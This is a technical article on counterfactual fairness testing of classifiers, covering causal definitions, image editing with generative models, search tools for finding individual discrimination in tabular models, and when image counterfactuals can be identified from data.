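# Counterfactual fairness testing of deep networks on image inputs

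## What a counterfactual fairness test asks, in a table and in an image

Counterfactual fairness testing checks a trained machine-learning model for discrimination. The tester takes a person whom the model has already classified, changes that person's sex, race or another sensitive attribute (a characteristic on which the output should not depend) in the input, and runs the model again. A different output is evidence that the attribute, or something that follows from it, influenced the decision. Researchers first developed the method for tables of data, such as loan applications and exam scores, where the sensitive attribute has its own column. Since about 2019 they have also applied it to deep networks, models built from many layers of simple computing units, that take images as input. An image has no such column, so the tester has to produce a new picture, usually with a second network,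 and the test result then depends partly on how well that second network works.

### The definition and its causal model

The formal definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the person's other observed features, U for everything relevant that nobody observed, and Ŷ for the model's prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every output y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute,

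$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a\big).$$

Both sides condition on the same facts about the actual person. They differ only in the subscript, which gives the value the attribute is set to. The attribute keeps its real value on the left and is set to a′ on the right, where everything the attribute causes changes with it.

That last clause requires a theory of what causes what, and Kusner and colleagues take theirs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has background variables U, which nothing else in the model causes; observable variables V, here A and X; and functions F, each of which computes one observable variable from its causes and the background variables. Intervening on A means replacing its equation with a constant. The other equations stay the same, so the change can affect only variables downstream of A.

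Computing a counterfactual for one person takes three steps. In abduction, the tester infers the person's unobserved U from what was observed about them. In action, the tester replaces the equation for A with the new value. In prediction, the tester runs the altered equations forward with the same U to get the features this person would have had, then gives those features to the predictor. The observations often do not determine U exactly, so abduction yields a probability distribution over U, which is one reason the definition compares probabilities rather than single outputs.

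### A worked example

Suppose a score follows the equation X = 60 + 10A + U, where A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and a model approves anyone whose score is at least 70. An applicant has A = 1 and X = 74. Abduction gives U = 74 − 60 − 10 = 4. Action sets A to 0. Prediction gives X = 60 + 0 + 4 = 64, so the model rejects the applicant. Losing the ten points that came with group membership changes the decision, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

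Now suppose the tester skips the causal model and just overwrites column A. The new row has A = 0 and X = 74, and the approval stands because the tested model uses only X. The row is a valid input, but it describes a different person, because a score of 74 with A = 0 requires U = 14. Kusner and colleagues make this point in their supplement with an almost identical equation, X = A + U. People who share a value of X but differ in A also differ in U, so comparing them does not compare a person with his own counterfactual.

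Overwriting the column is still a test in its own right, and software engineers adopted it widely. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) called what it detects causal discrimination; later work mostly calls it individual discrimination. *MAFT* (2024) defines an input x as an individual discriminatory instance if some other input x′ has the same non-sensitive attributes, differs on a sensitive one, and receives a different label. For models that output a probability, *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) counts only differences larger than a tolerance ε. *Fairness Testing* scores a program by the share of its possible inputs for which such an x′ exists.

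The test is practical because the tester only has to check whether the two outputs match. The tester needs no theory of how race or sex affects people's lives and no record of which decisions were correct. A second model in the example shows what the tester gives up. It uses both columns and approves when X − 10A is at least 70.

| Input | A | X | Model 1: approve if X ≥ 70 | Model 2: approve if X − 10A ≥ 70 |
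|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as observed | 1 | 74 | approve | reject |
| Column A overwritten | 0 | 74 | approve | approve |
| Change propagated to X | 0 | 64 | reject | reject |

The two tests give opposite results for both models. Model 1 does not use A, so it cannot show individual discrimination for any applicant, yet it fails counterfactual fairness. Model 2 shows individual discrimination but is counterfactually fair for everybody, because X − 10A equals 60 + U, which does not depend on A. Kusner and colleagues describe a case like Model 1 in car insurance. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also like red cars but crash no more often than anyone else. An insurer that bases premiums on car colour alone charges that race more, although it never looks at race. In a linear version of this example, a regression on both colour and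 race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness itself, and is counterfactually fair.

Choosing the right comparison is partly a moral question. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) imagine a university that grants tenure on publications alone and refuses it to Clara, a mother with 12 papers. Mike, who also had 12, was refused too, so comparing Clara with him gives her no case for discrimination. Vincent, who had 18, got tenure. If Clara published about six fewer papers because of motherhood, then Vincent is the man she would have been, and comparing her with him does give her a case. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that using Mike by default is also a choice, but they do not claim that Vincent is the correct comparator.

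They show on real data how much it can change the result. Their decision rule for 21,790 law school applicants used only college grades and an admission test score. For each non-white applicant, they compared the rejection rate among 50 similar non-white applicants with the rate among 50 white ones. When they chose white applicants whose grades and scores were close to the applicant's actual ones, they found 61 possible cases of discrimination. When they first used a causal model to adjust the grades and scores to what the applicant would have had if white, they found 337. For sex the two counts were close, 229 and 253, which they attributed to a weaker effect of sex on grades and scores. The gap between the two tests thus roughly depends on the size of the attribute's assumed downstream effects, and a tester who gets those effects wrong will get the second count wrong.

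Papers do not always name their tests according to this division, so the procedure is a safer guide than the name. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) uses "counterfactual unfairness" when it only overwrites the column. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the attribute and also updates the features that depend on it, but classifies the result as individual discrimination.

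### Group fairness

A separate tradition compares groups and constructs no alternative versions of anyone. Group fairness is the equality of some statistic between groups of people. The simplest candidate is the approval rate, and equality there goes by the name demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this rules out even a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the true outcome is more common in one group. They proposed equalized odds instead: among people with the same true label Y, the prediction must be independent of the attribute. With two labels and two groups,

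$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\},$$

so both groups have the same rate of true positives and the same rate of false positives. A tester can estimate these rates from labelled data without any causal model. The price is that opposite errors can cancel. Galhotra and colleagues give the case of a loan program that treats one pair of otherwise identical applicants differently by race, and another pair differently in the opposite direction. A comparison of the two groups' approval rates shows nothing wrong.

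### From a column to a picture

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a hiring model whose only inputs are hair length and work experience. Both correlate with gender in the data, but the model has no gender column, so a tester has no gender value to change. Every image classifier has the same problem. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 brightness values, none of which records the person's sex. Any sign of sex the network can use, such as a beard, a jawline or perhaps the cut of a collar, is a pattern across thousands of these values.

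Two things therefore have to stand in for the column. One is a function that reads the attribute off the picture, in practice a human annotator or another classifier. The other is a transformation T that changes the attribute and preserves the rest. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, set the problem up in this way, and the test that results is short. A model M passes on an image x if

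$$M(x) = M(T(x)).$$

Real photographs cannot easily replace T(x). The tester would need a picture of the same person with different secondary sex characteristics. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that such a picture is close to impossible to collect. Comparing photographs of different men and women is easy, but those photographs also differ in other ways. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) give hairstyle and background as examples in *Gender Slopes* and doubt that anyone could control for all such factors.

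The difficulty hides in the phrase "preserves the rest", because the two tests from the tables return here in a less visible form. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, stay close to Kusner's definition and carry out all three steps on a picture. An encoder network E compresses the image x and its list of attributes a into a latent code, a compact internal representation that plays the part of U. That is abduction. A small causal model over the attributes then makes the change and updates whatever follows from it: if the model contains an arrow from youth to hair colour, making a face older may also turn the hair grey. A generator network G finally draws the picture from the old code and the new attributes a<sub>c</sub>:

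$$x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c).$$

Dash and colleagues argue that skipping the middle step can make a test unrealistic. For example, age may affect the relative size of the organs in a medical scan. An editor that changes the signs of age but not organ size would then produce a scan of a patient who could hardly exist.

Joo and Kärkkäinen also cite Kusner's definition but hold more constant. They confine the edit to the skin of the face and fix attributes such as smiling and apparent age, because the editor might have learned to change them along with sex or race. This is closer to overwriting a column in a table. Jung and colleagues let the beard, jawline and hairline change with sex, but treat hair length as correlated with sex and not caused by it. Each choice is a causal assumption, and it can change the test result. The same classifier, if it relies on hair length, can pass when T leaves the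 hair alone and fail when T changes it. More photographs may not settle which assumption is right because, as Dash and colleagues note, two causal models can agree on all the observed data, and even on the outcome of every intervention, and still imply different counterfactuals.

### The flip rate

An original image and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. A test on N pairs usually reports the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model gives two different predictions:

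$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{M(x_i) \neq M(T(x_i))\}.$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If the label changes in 100 of 1,000 pairs, the flip rate is 10%. Jung and colleagues call this quantity counterfactual disparity.

The number doesn't show the direction of the changes. Those 100 flips might be 50 faces that gained a favourable label and 50 that lost it, or 100 that lost it. Black and colleagues separate the two groups for this reason, although they pair people by statistical matching rather than with a causal model. The number can also easily be zero for bad reasons, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label never flips, and no classifier flips if T returns the picture unchanged.

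A label can also flip for reasons other than the changed attribute. An editor that compresses and redraws an image alters small details even when no change is requested, and those alterations may be enough to change the classifier's label. Dash and colleagues therefore use the reconstruction as their baseline, which is the image the editor produces when the attributes are left unchanged. They compare the classifier's label for the counterfactual with its label for the reconstruction, so that both images have been through the editor.

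In some neighbouring fields, a high flip rate is desirable. Researchers who build counterfactual explanations look for a small edit that changes a classifier's output, and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports a flip rate of 96.15% on celebrity faces as a success. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful samples with harmless edits of them, so an ideal model would flip every time. The target is zero only in a fairness test, because there the tester has already decided that the edit should not change the output.

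### The networks that testers examine

The tests cover three families of network. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and computes how well each filter matches the patch at each position. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as an eye or the outline of a chin. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the network needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every unit.

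A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Its usual inputs are text and speech. To classify an image, the designer feeds it rows of pixels, patches, or the outputs of a convolutional network in a fixed order, and a last layer turns the final hidden state into a label.

A transformer for images cuts the picture into square patches and converts each patch into a vector. It then updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, an operation called attention. The network computes these weights separately for each picture. Two distant regions can affect one another in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network that influence has to spread through several layers. Computing the flip rate requires only the final label, so the same pairs can be used to test all three.

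### The generators that edit the pictures

The models used to edit the images have changed more than the test itself. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. A variational autoencoder also trains the codes to follow a simple probability distribution, so that a code drawn at random from it decodes into a plausible image. Joo and Kärkkäinen used FaderNetwork, which passes the attribute to the decoder separately and trains the encoder until another network can no longer recover the attribute from the code. To edit an image, the tester keeps its code and changes the attribute value.

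A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that turns codes into images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The two are trained against each other. GAN images are usually sharper than those of a variational autoencoder, but a basic GAN has no encoder, so it cannot perform abduction on a given photograph. Dash and colleagues trained an encoder alongside the generator. In an early demonstration, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, 2019) used a GAN to alter single characteristics of celebrity faces and recorded how a smile classifier's output changed. Joo and Kärkkäinen objected that the method shifts the code along a direction in a space where sex, age and race are entangled, which makes it hard to change one without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues chose CycleGAN,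 a pair of generators that translate between two collections of photographs, such as those of two racial groups. Its training penalises any difference between an original image and the result of translating it to the other collection and back.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it over many small steps. For an edit, the original picture and often a written instruction guide each step. Jung and colleagues used a diffusion model called InstructPix2Pix because earlier autoencoders and GANs produced poor images or changed parts of the image that should have stayed the same. With InstructPix2Pix, testing a new attribute requires a new instruction but no retraining.

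Flow models connect noise and images by a continuous or invertible map. Normalizing flows, the older kind, stack layers that each have an exact inverse, so each image has one exact code, and decoding it returns the image, up to rounding. Newer flow-matching models use a network trained to predict the velocity at which a sample should move from noise towards an image. A numerical solver follows the resulting path, and solving it backwards from an image gives an approximate code. Even an exact code guarantees only a faithful reconstruction of the original image. Changing the attribute can also change other features, depending on the associations the model learned from its training photographs.

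## Tests built for tables and how they search for violations

In a table, the tester makes the altered record by overwriting one number, but choosing which records to alter is hard. Changing an applicant's sex may have no effect on a network's output in almost every case and still affect it for a few combinations of age, job and working hours, which may be absent from the tester's data. Software engineers have therefore concentrated on searching for violations by generating new records. A violation is a record on which the test subject, the trained model being tested for fairness, shows individual discrimination.

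### Random sampling and local search

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built in 2017, samples at random. The user supplies a schema that lists the columns and their permitted values. Themis draws a record uniformly from the schema, tries the other values of the sensitive attribute, and notes whether any of them changes the output. After r records, of which a share p were violations, the margin of error is

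$$\text{error} = z^{*}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}},$$

where z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Themis stops once the error falls below the user's limit. If 13% of records are violations, a margin of five percentage points takes about 174 records, and a margin of one point about 4,345. Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 pieces of decision software. Researchers had designed 12 of them to avoid discrimination, yet some of these still discriminated on as much as 98% of part of the input space.

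Random sampling estimates the share of violations well but finds few examples when violations are rare. Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) presented in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, first samples at random in a global phase and keeps the violations as seeds. Its local phase then makes small changes to the non-sensitive columns of each seed. A trained model usually gives similar inputs the same output, so a neighbour of a violation is probably a violation too. Aequitas chooses which column to change using probabilities based on how often changing each column has produced a violation. Up to 70% of the inputs it generated were violations.

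### Symbolic execution

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) presents a method, usually called symbolic generation, designed to reach regions that random draws miss. The method queries the model around a record and fits a small decision tree to the predictions. The record's path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "age above 40" and "hours at most 35". The method negates one condition and passes the list to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions or reports that none exist. If the solver finds a record, it belongs to a different branch of the tree.

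Symbolic generation is a black-box test, meaning it uses only the model's outputs. It is slow on deep networks because its solver requires a lot of computation (*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, 2022). A small tree may also approximate a deep network poorly.

### Gradient search, step by step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, replaced the solver with gradients. For each column in a record, the gradient gives how fast a chosen measure of the network's output changes as that column's value rises. One backward pass computes the gradient, but this requires access to the network's internals, so the test is white-box. Their tool, ADF, has the same two phases as Aequitas.

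The global phase takes a record x from the training data and works as follows:

1. Try every other value of the sensitive attribute. If the label changes, store x as a violation and move to the next record.
2. Otherwise, pick the altered copy whose output is furthest from that of x. Call it x′.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of prediction error, at both x and x′.
4. In each non-sensitive column where the two gradients have the same sign, move the value one unit in that direction in both records. Leave the other columns alone.
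5. Return any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and go back to step 1, at most ten times.

These moves push both records towards the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the label changes. Records with nearly equal outputs would probably cross it together and reveal no violation, but a larger gap between the outputs makes it more likely that one record crosses first.

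Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts from a 13-column census record whether a person earns more than $50,000. The person works 40 hours a week, and the native country is missing, which the data encode as 100. Changing the person's sex does not change the predicted label. After one round of ADF, the hours have risen to 41, three other coded columns have moved by one, and the country code has dropped to 39, the highest valid code. Changing the sex in this new record does change the prediction, so the record is a violation. But the country codes are arbitrary, so a one-unit step in them is not a small change in any ordinary sense, and here the step replaced a missing value with a particular country.

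In the local phase the two records already lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and ADF tries to keep them there. It therefore prefers columns that have little influence on the output. If g and g′ are the gradients at the two records, ADF chooses non-sensitive column i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{1/(|g_i|+|g'_i|)}{\sum_j 1/(|g_j|+|g'_j|)},$$

then moves its value up or down by one at random and checks the new record. In the census example, hours per week had a probability of 0.61, and lowering it from 41 back to 40 gave another violation. ADF makes 1,000 such attempts for each seed.

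Zhang and colleagues compared the tools on six-layer fully connected networks, using census, German credit and Portuguese bank data in six combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. ADF found on average 25 times as many distinct violations as Aequitas. Each extra seed brings another 1,000 local attempts, so much of that gap comes from the global phase, where ADF found 334 to 872 seeds per combination and Aequitas found 37 to 175. When both started from the same seeds, ADF's local phase found about two and a half times as many violations. With 500 seconds for each tool, ADF found 6.5 times as many violations as symbolic generation because it was faster; the share of records that were violations was almost the same (42.8% for ADF against 41.5%). The paper also extends ADF to text classifiers, where a step replaces a word with a similar one.

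EIDIG, a successor to ADF, adds momentum to the global phase, so each step also carries over part of the earlier gradients. In the local phase it recomputes the gradients less often. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran both tools on 16 combinations of dataset and sensitive attributes. EIDIG found only 3% more violations than ADF on average, but took 28% of the time.

### Plausible records and genetic search

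None of these methods checks whether a generated record could belong to anyone, beyond keeping each value in its range. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, give the example of a loan to a ten-year-old. Their tool, LIMI, trains a GAN on the table and searches among its latent codes instead of among the columns. It decodes random codes into records, asks the test subject to label them, and keeps those labelled with high confidence. It then fits a flat boundary, w·z + b = 0, between the codes z that lead to one label and those that lead to the other. A new random code lies at a signed distance

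$$d = \frac{w^{\top}z + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

from this boundary. LIMI moves the code onto the boundary in one step, takes a candidate on either side, decodes both, and overwrites the sensitive column. Xiao and colleagues report 9.42 times as many violations as six earlier methods on average, at 8.71 times the speed, with records 19.65% closer to the real data on their measure of naturalness.

Quan and colleagues suggest a different improvement, which is to spend more effort on finding seeds. They gave ADF, EIDIG and a third white-box tool, NeuronFair, a fixed total of 100,000 local attempts and varied how many seeds these were divided among. ADF found 17,694 violations with 100 seeds and 1,000 attempts each, and 27,525 with 500 seeds and 200 attempts each. The other two tools improved in the same way.

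GRFT searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates to make new ones. It starts with 100 random variations on a real record and scores each by how much the model's output changes when only the sensitive values change. It then swaps column values between high scorers, makes random changes, and repeats the cycle until it finds violations or runs out of iterations. The local phase, which has no guidance, moves a random non-sensitive column by one unit and undoes the move if the result is not a violation. An earlier tool, ExpGA, used a genetic algorithm in the local phase.

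The comparison covered six methods, five datasets and 261 models. Five of the models were ordinary networks, 64 were networks the researchers had repaired to make them fairer, and 192 were quantized networks, which store their numbers at lower precision to run on small devices. The table shows the violations found in the ordinary networks.

| Method | Census, race | German credit, gender | Bank, age | Mean over 16 combinations | Mean time (seconds) |
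|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 45,150 | 30,052 | 236,844 | 140,958 | 40,573 |
| EIDIG | 53,986 | 31,285 | 257,761 | 145,420 | 11,457 |
| NeuronFair | 37,366 | 136,119 | 198,884 | 138,038 | 33,528 |
| ExpGA | 33 | 0 | 9,023 | 13,827 | 22,035 |
| LIMI | 17,848 | 10,724 | 16,809 | 11,849 | 1,560 |
| GRFT | 400,136 | 269,214 | 138,389 | 358,843 | 68 |

GRFT is by far the fastest and finds the most violations in 14 of the 16 combinations. Quan and colleagues write that it leads in all 16, but EIDIG is ahead in their own figures on age in the bank data and on age and race together in the census data. LIMI has the lowest mean, which looks hard to reconcile with the result of Xiao and colleagues. One likely reason is that Quan and colleagues let each search finish its work on 1,000 starting records, which took ADF more than eleven hours, so being slow did not lower a tool's violation count.

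### Why finding nothing does not prove fairness

Each column of that table describes a single network. ExpGA found no gender discrimination in the German credit network, where GRFT found 269,214 violations. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) explains that testing under-approximates, meaning it can find counterexamples to fairness but cannot prove that none exist.

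The tool PyCT searches for violations with concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". It runs the network on a real record while treating the sensitive value as an unknown. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is a branch in a program. For each unit, PyCT records the condition on the unknown that decided the branch, then uses a solver to look for a value that takes the other branch. In a toy network with the record (0, 5), whose first entry is the sensitive attribute, the solver finds the value 6, and changing the record to (6, 5) changes the label.

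*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports violations in 23 of 25 networks. Random sampling had given a violation rate of 0% for four of these, all trained on bank data. The sampling ran for 100 rounds, each taking 100 records from the dataset and altering the age at random. A true rate of about 0.03% could still produce no violations in 10,000 independent draws, and the sampling did not try every age for each record.

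Test results can be even more misleading for repaired networks. Retraining with ADF's or EIDIG's violations cut one census network's sampled violation rate from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but the concolic search still found violations in every retrained version. Quan and colleagues retrained networks on copies of the training data with the sensitive column flipped. ADF then found 979 violations on average, while GRFT found 7,217. On some other repaired networks, all six tools found no violations because the repair had damaged accuracy so badly that the networks gave every input the same label.

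Proving that a network is fair requires searching every branch. PyFair, an extension of PyCT, can do this only for small networks. Within 30 minutes, it verified two of five networks in which the researchers had cut all connections from the age column.

### Why a count of violations is not a rate

Most of the 400,136 violations on race come from the local phase, so they are small variations on a much smaller number of seeds. The count therefore doesn't measure how many people, or what share of people, the census network discriminates against. More local attempts would probably have raised the count without any change to the network.

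*Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) found that the predominant measure in the field is the share of generated records that are violations. This share is not a population rate, because a search deliberately generates records where violations are likely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on race in the census data, violations made up 40% of ADF's distinct records and 9% of those from Aequitas, for the same network. The concolic study randomly sampled the dataset for 12 other networks trained on census data and found shares between 0.8% and 2.5%. The share also depends on how developers trained the network. Across 10,800 cases, Du and Chen found that poorly tuned training settings often made violations harder for the tools to find, while biased training data made them easier, and that such changes could alter which tool performed best.

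Themis estimates a rate, but for records drawn uniformly from the schema, so rare combinations of age, job and income count as much as common ones. Galhotra and colleagues therefore defined a separate measure, apparent discrimination, for the inputs a system receives in use. To estimate how many of its applicants are affected, a bank has to overwrite the protected attribute in a random sample of their records. The search tools are better suited to finding faults and supplying records for retraining.

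### When overwriting a column makes an implausible record

Even in a table, changing one column alone can produce a record that could not describe a real person. LIMI does not solve this, because it generates a plausible record and then overwrites the sensitive column. *TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the sensitive column is tied to the others using mutual information, which is zero when two columns are independent and higher the more one reveals about the other. In census data, sex and the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", have a mutual information of 0.27. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, no pair exceeds 0.05.

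TabChange overwrites the column when its highest mutual information with any other is at most 0.1. Otherwise, it edits the record with an encoder and decoder trained much like FaderNetwork. To check the results, Dahal and colleagues mined each dataset for constraints, or patterns that its records follow, and counted how many altered records satisfied them. At least 99% of overwritten COMPAS records did. In a synthetic dataset with strong ties between columns, nearly all overwritten records broke a constraint.

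In the German credit dataset, neither sex nor age has an association above 0.04 with any other column, so TabChange overwrites them and leaves the rest of the record alone. Yet only 45% of the records with a changed sex and 43% of those with a changed age satisfied the constraints. Checking columns two at a time can evidently miss patterns that involve several, although some of the mined patterns may be accidental because the dataset has only 1,000 records. A variational autoencoder raised the shares to 85% and 79%, but it changed more about each person, and its records lay several times further from the originals.

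### What the search methods need, and what pixels lack

All of these tools start from a known column, which a photograph does not have. They also rely on the column having few possible values, because they run the model once for each alternative. An image tester can still list the values, but each value no longer determines a single altered input, because many different pictures could show the same man as a woman.

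Changing a protected attribute in a table means overwriting one number, which takes almost no time and leaves every other column as it was. GRFT can therefore find hundreds of thousands of violations in about a minute. An image editor has to run a network for each change, and its edits are inexact. At one second per edit, a million checks would take more than eleven days.

The local phase of the search is the part that fails most completely on images. A census record with 13 coded columns has at most 26 neighbours one unit away, many of which describe a person who could exist, whereas a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 300,000, all of which look like the same photograph. Gradients are still easy to compute, but following them through pixel values tends to produce an adversarial example, an image whose label changes although a viewer sees almost no difference. Such an example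 would show that the classifier is sensitive to noise, but it would not be evidence about sex or race. Searching among latent codes avoids part of the problem, since a short step there can give another realistic face. Xiao and colleagues also tried LIMI on image data.

These obstacles may help explain why research has focused more on tables than on images. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 100 papers published up to 2023, of which 55% tested models on tables and 24% on images. Among the papers in software engineering venues, where most of the search tools appeared, the shares were 79% and 8%.

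## Theory: when data determine a counterfactual image

An editor returns only one of the many pictures that could show the same man as a woman. More training photographs make that picture sharper and more lifelike, but not necessarily closer to the counterfactual in Kusner and colleagues' definition, because no photograph shows what the same person would have looked like with another sex. A counterfactual is identifiable if it has the same value in every permitted causal model that fits the observed data. Otherwise, two editors can both fit the data perfectly and produce different pictures, and a classifier may pass the test with one and fail it with the other.

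### Attributes first, then pixels

The theory divides the making of an image into the same two stages as Dash and colleagues' editor. Attributes first cause one another, as they would in a table, and a rendering function g then turns the attributes v and some noise u<sub>x</sub> into pixels:

$$x = g(v, u_x).$$

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, call this an augmented structural causal model. The noise covers everything the labels leave out. Some unlabelled features, such as a smile, may depend only on the noise, while others, such as wrinkles, also depend on the attributes. Pan and Bareinboim also assume that a labelling function h can recover the attributes from any picture, so a picture of a face always shows whether the person is old or grey-haired.

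*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two stages to brain scans. Genotype, sex and age affect brain volume. Brain volume and age affect the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. The scan shows both volumes, the folds of the patient's brain and the quirks of the scanner. To work out how the scan would look if the brain had been smaller, the modeller computes a new ventricular volume, using the noise inferred for this patient, then redraws the scan with the new volumes and the old u<sub>x</sub>.

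Abduction, the step that infers the noise, therefore has to recover a few numbers for the attributes and a noise vector for the image. That vector may have as many dimensions as the image has pixels, and nobody has a scientific theory of how it affects the image.

### How deep structural causal models recover the noise

A deep structural causal model uses neural networks as its equations. Pawlowski and colleagues introduced the approach in 2020, with a variational autoencoder as the rendering function. From the photograph's latent code z and the attributes, the decoder predicts a mean μ and a scale σ for every pixel, and whatever the mean misses remains as a residual ε:

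$$\varepsilon = \frac{x - \mu(z, v)}{\sigma(z, v)}, \qquad x_c = \mu(z, v_c) + \sigma(z, v_c)\,\varepsilon.$$

The pair (z, ε) serves as u<sub>x</sub>. The second equation returns the original photograph exactly if the attributes stay the same, and the counterfactual x<sub>c</sub> if they change to v<sub>c</sub>.

Later models replaced the autoencoder with stronger generators. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) run a diffusion model backwards from the photograph, conditioned on the person's actual attributes, to get a noise map the size of the image. They then denoise this map conditioned on the new attributes. The map holds mostly low-level structure and does not explicitly preserve the image's high-level content, so they train a second network to compress that content into a code, which they keep fixed throughout denoising.

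Each design defines a photograph's noise differently, as a code and a residual, a single code, a noise map, or a noise map and a code. Vishnubhatla and colleagues conclude that the recovered states are properties of the model, not of the images.

### Two editors that fit the same data

A picture with only two numbers is enough to show the problem. Let the noise U = (U₁, U₂) follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, independent of the sensitive attribute A. When A = 0 the picture equals the noise, X = U. When A = 1, consider two possible mechanisms:

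$$\text{shift: } X = (U_1 + 3,\; U_2), \qquad \text{rotation: } X = (3 - U_2,\; U_1).$$

The rotation turns the noise by 90 degrees before adding (3, 0). A standard Gaussian is round, so turning it leaves its distribution unchanged. Under either mechanism, pictures with A = 1 form the same cloud centred on (3, 0). We could not tell the mechanisms apart from any number of labelled pictures, or from an experiment that assigned A at random, because the experiment would produce the same two clouds.

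Now take the picture (1, 0), with A = 0, and a classifier that approves when the second number exceeds 0.5.

| | Shift | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise recovered from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Counterfactual picture | (4, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Decision on the original | reject | reject |
| Decision on the counterfactual | reject | approve |
| Flip rate over all pictures | 0% | 43% |

Under the shift, the second number never changes, so the decisions don't change either. Under the rotation, the original and counterfactual second numbers are two independent Gaussian draws. Each exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.309, so the probability that exactly one does, which flips the decision, is 2 × 0.309 × 0.691, or about 0.43. Rotations by other angles fit the data equally well, and a half-turn gives a flip rate of 62%. The data are therefore compatible with every flip rate from 0 to 62% for a classifier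 that approves 31% of both groups.

Pan and Bareinboim give an example with faces. Suppose that half of all people smile in their photographs, whatever their age. In one model, making a person older doesn't affect whether they smile, while in another it always reverses the smile. Half of the people at any age smile in both models, so photographs can't distinguish them, but a classifier that relies on smiles would never change its output in the first model and always change it in the second. Hardly anyone would believe the second model, given what people already know about smiling, but prior knowledge helps less with jaw shape or skin texture.

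Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled images alone almost never determine an image counterfactual, and that adding a correct causal diagram, which shows how attributes affect one another, is not enough. A diagram can show that sex affects the face, but not which woman's face corresponds to a given man's.

### Why order solves the problem for a single number

One further assumption is enough to determine the counterfactual for a single number. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) shows why, using a score that is uniform between 0 and 1 when A = 0 and between 1 and 2 when A = 1. Three mechanisms fit these data, with U uniform between 0 and 1. In this example, a person with A = 0 has a score of 0.8.

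| Mechanism | Recovered noise | Score had A been 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = A + U | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| X = A + 1 − U | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| X = U if A = 0, and 2 − U if A = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The top two mechanisms disagree about the noise but agree about the counterfactual. In each of them, the score moves in one direction as the noise rises, and the direction is the same for both values of A. In the last mechanism, the direction reverses. Strict monotonicity rules out the reversal, and everyone then keeps their rank. A person at the 80th percentile of one group would have been at the 80th percentile of the other, so

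$$x_c = F_{1}^{-1}\big(F_{0}(x)\big),$$

where F₀ and F₁ are the cumulative distributions of the score in the two groups. Both are observable, so the data determine the answer.

The assumption is strong because it means that no two members of a group would swap ranks if the attribute changed, even though sex or race may affect some people's scores much more than others'. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. They write that whether it is appropriate depends on the context.

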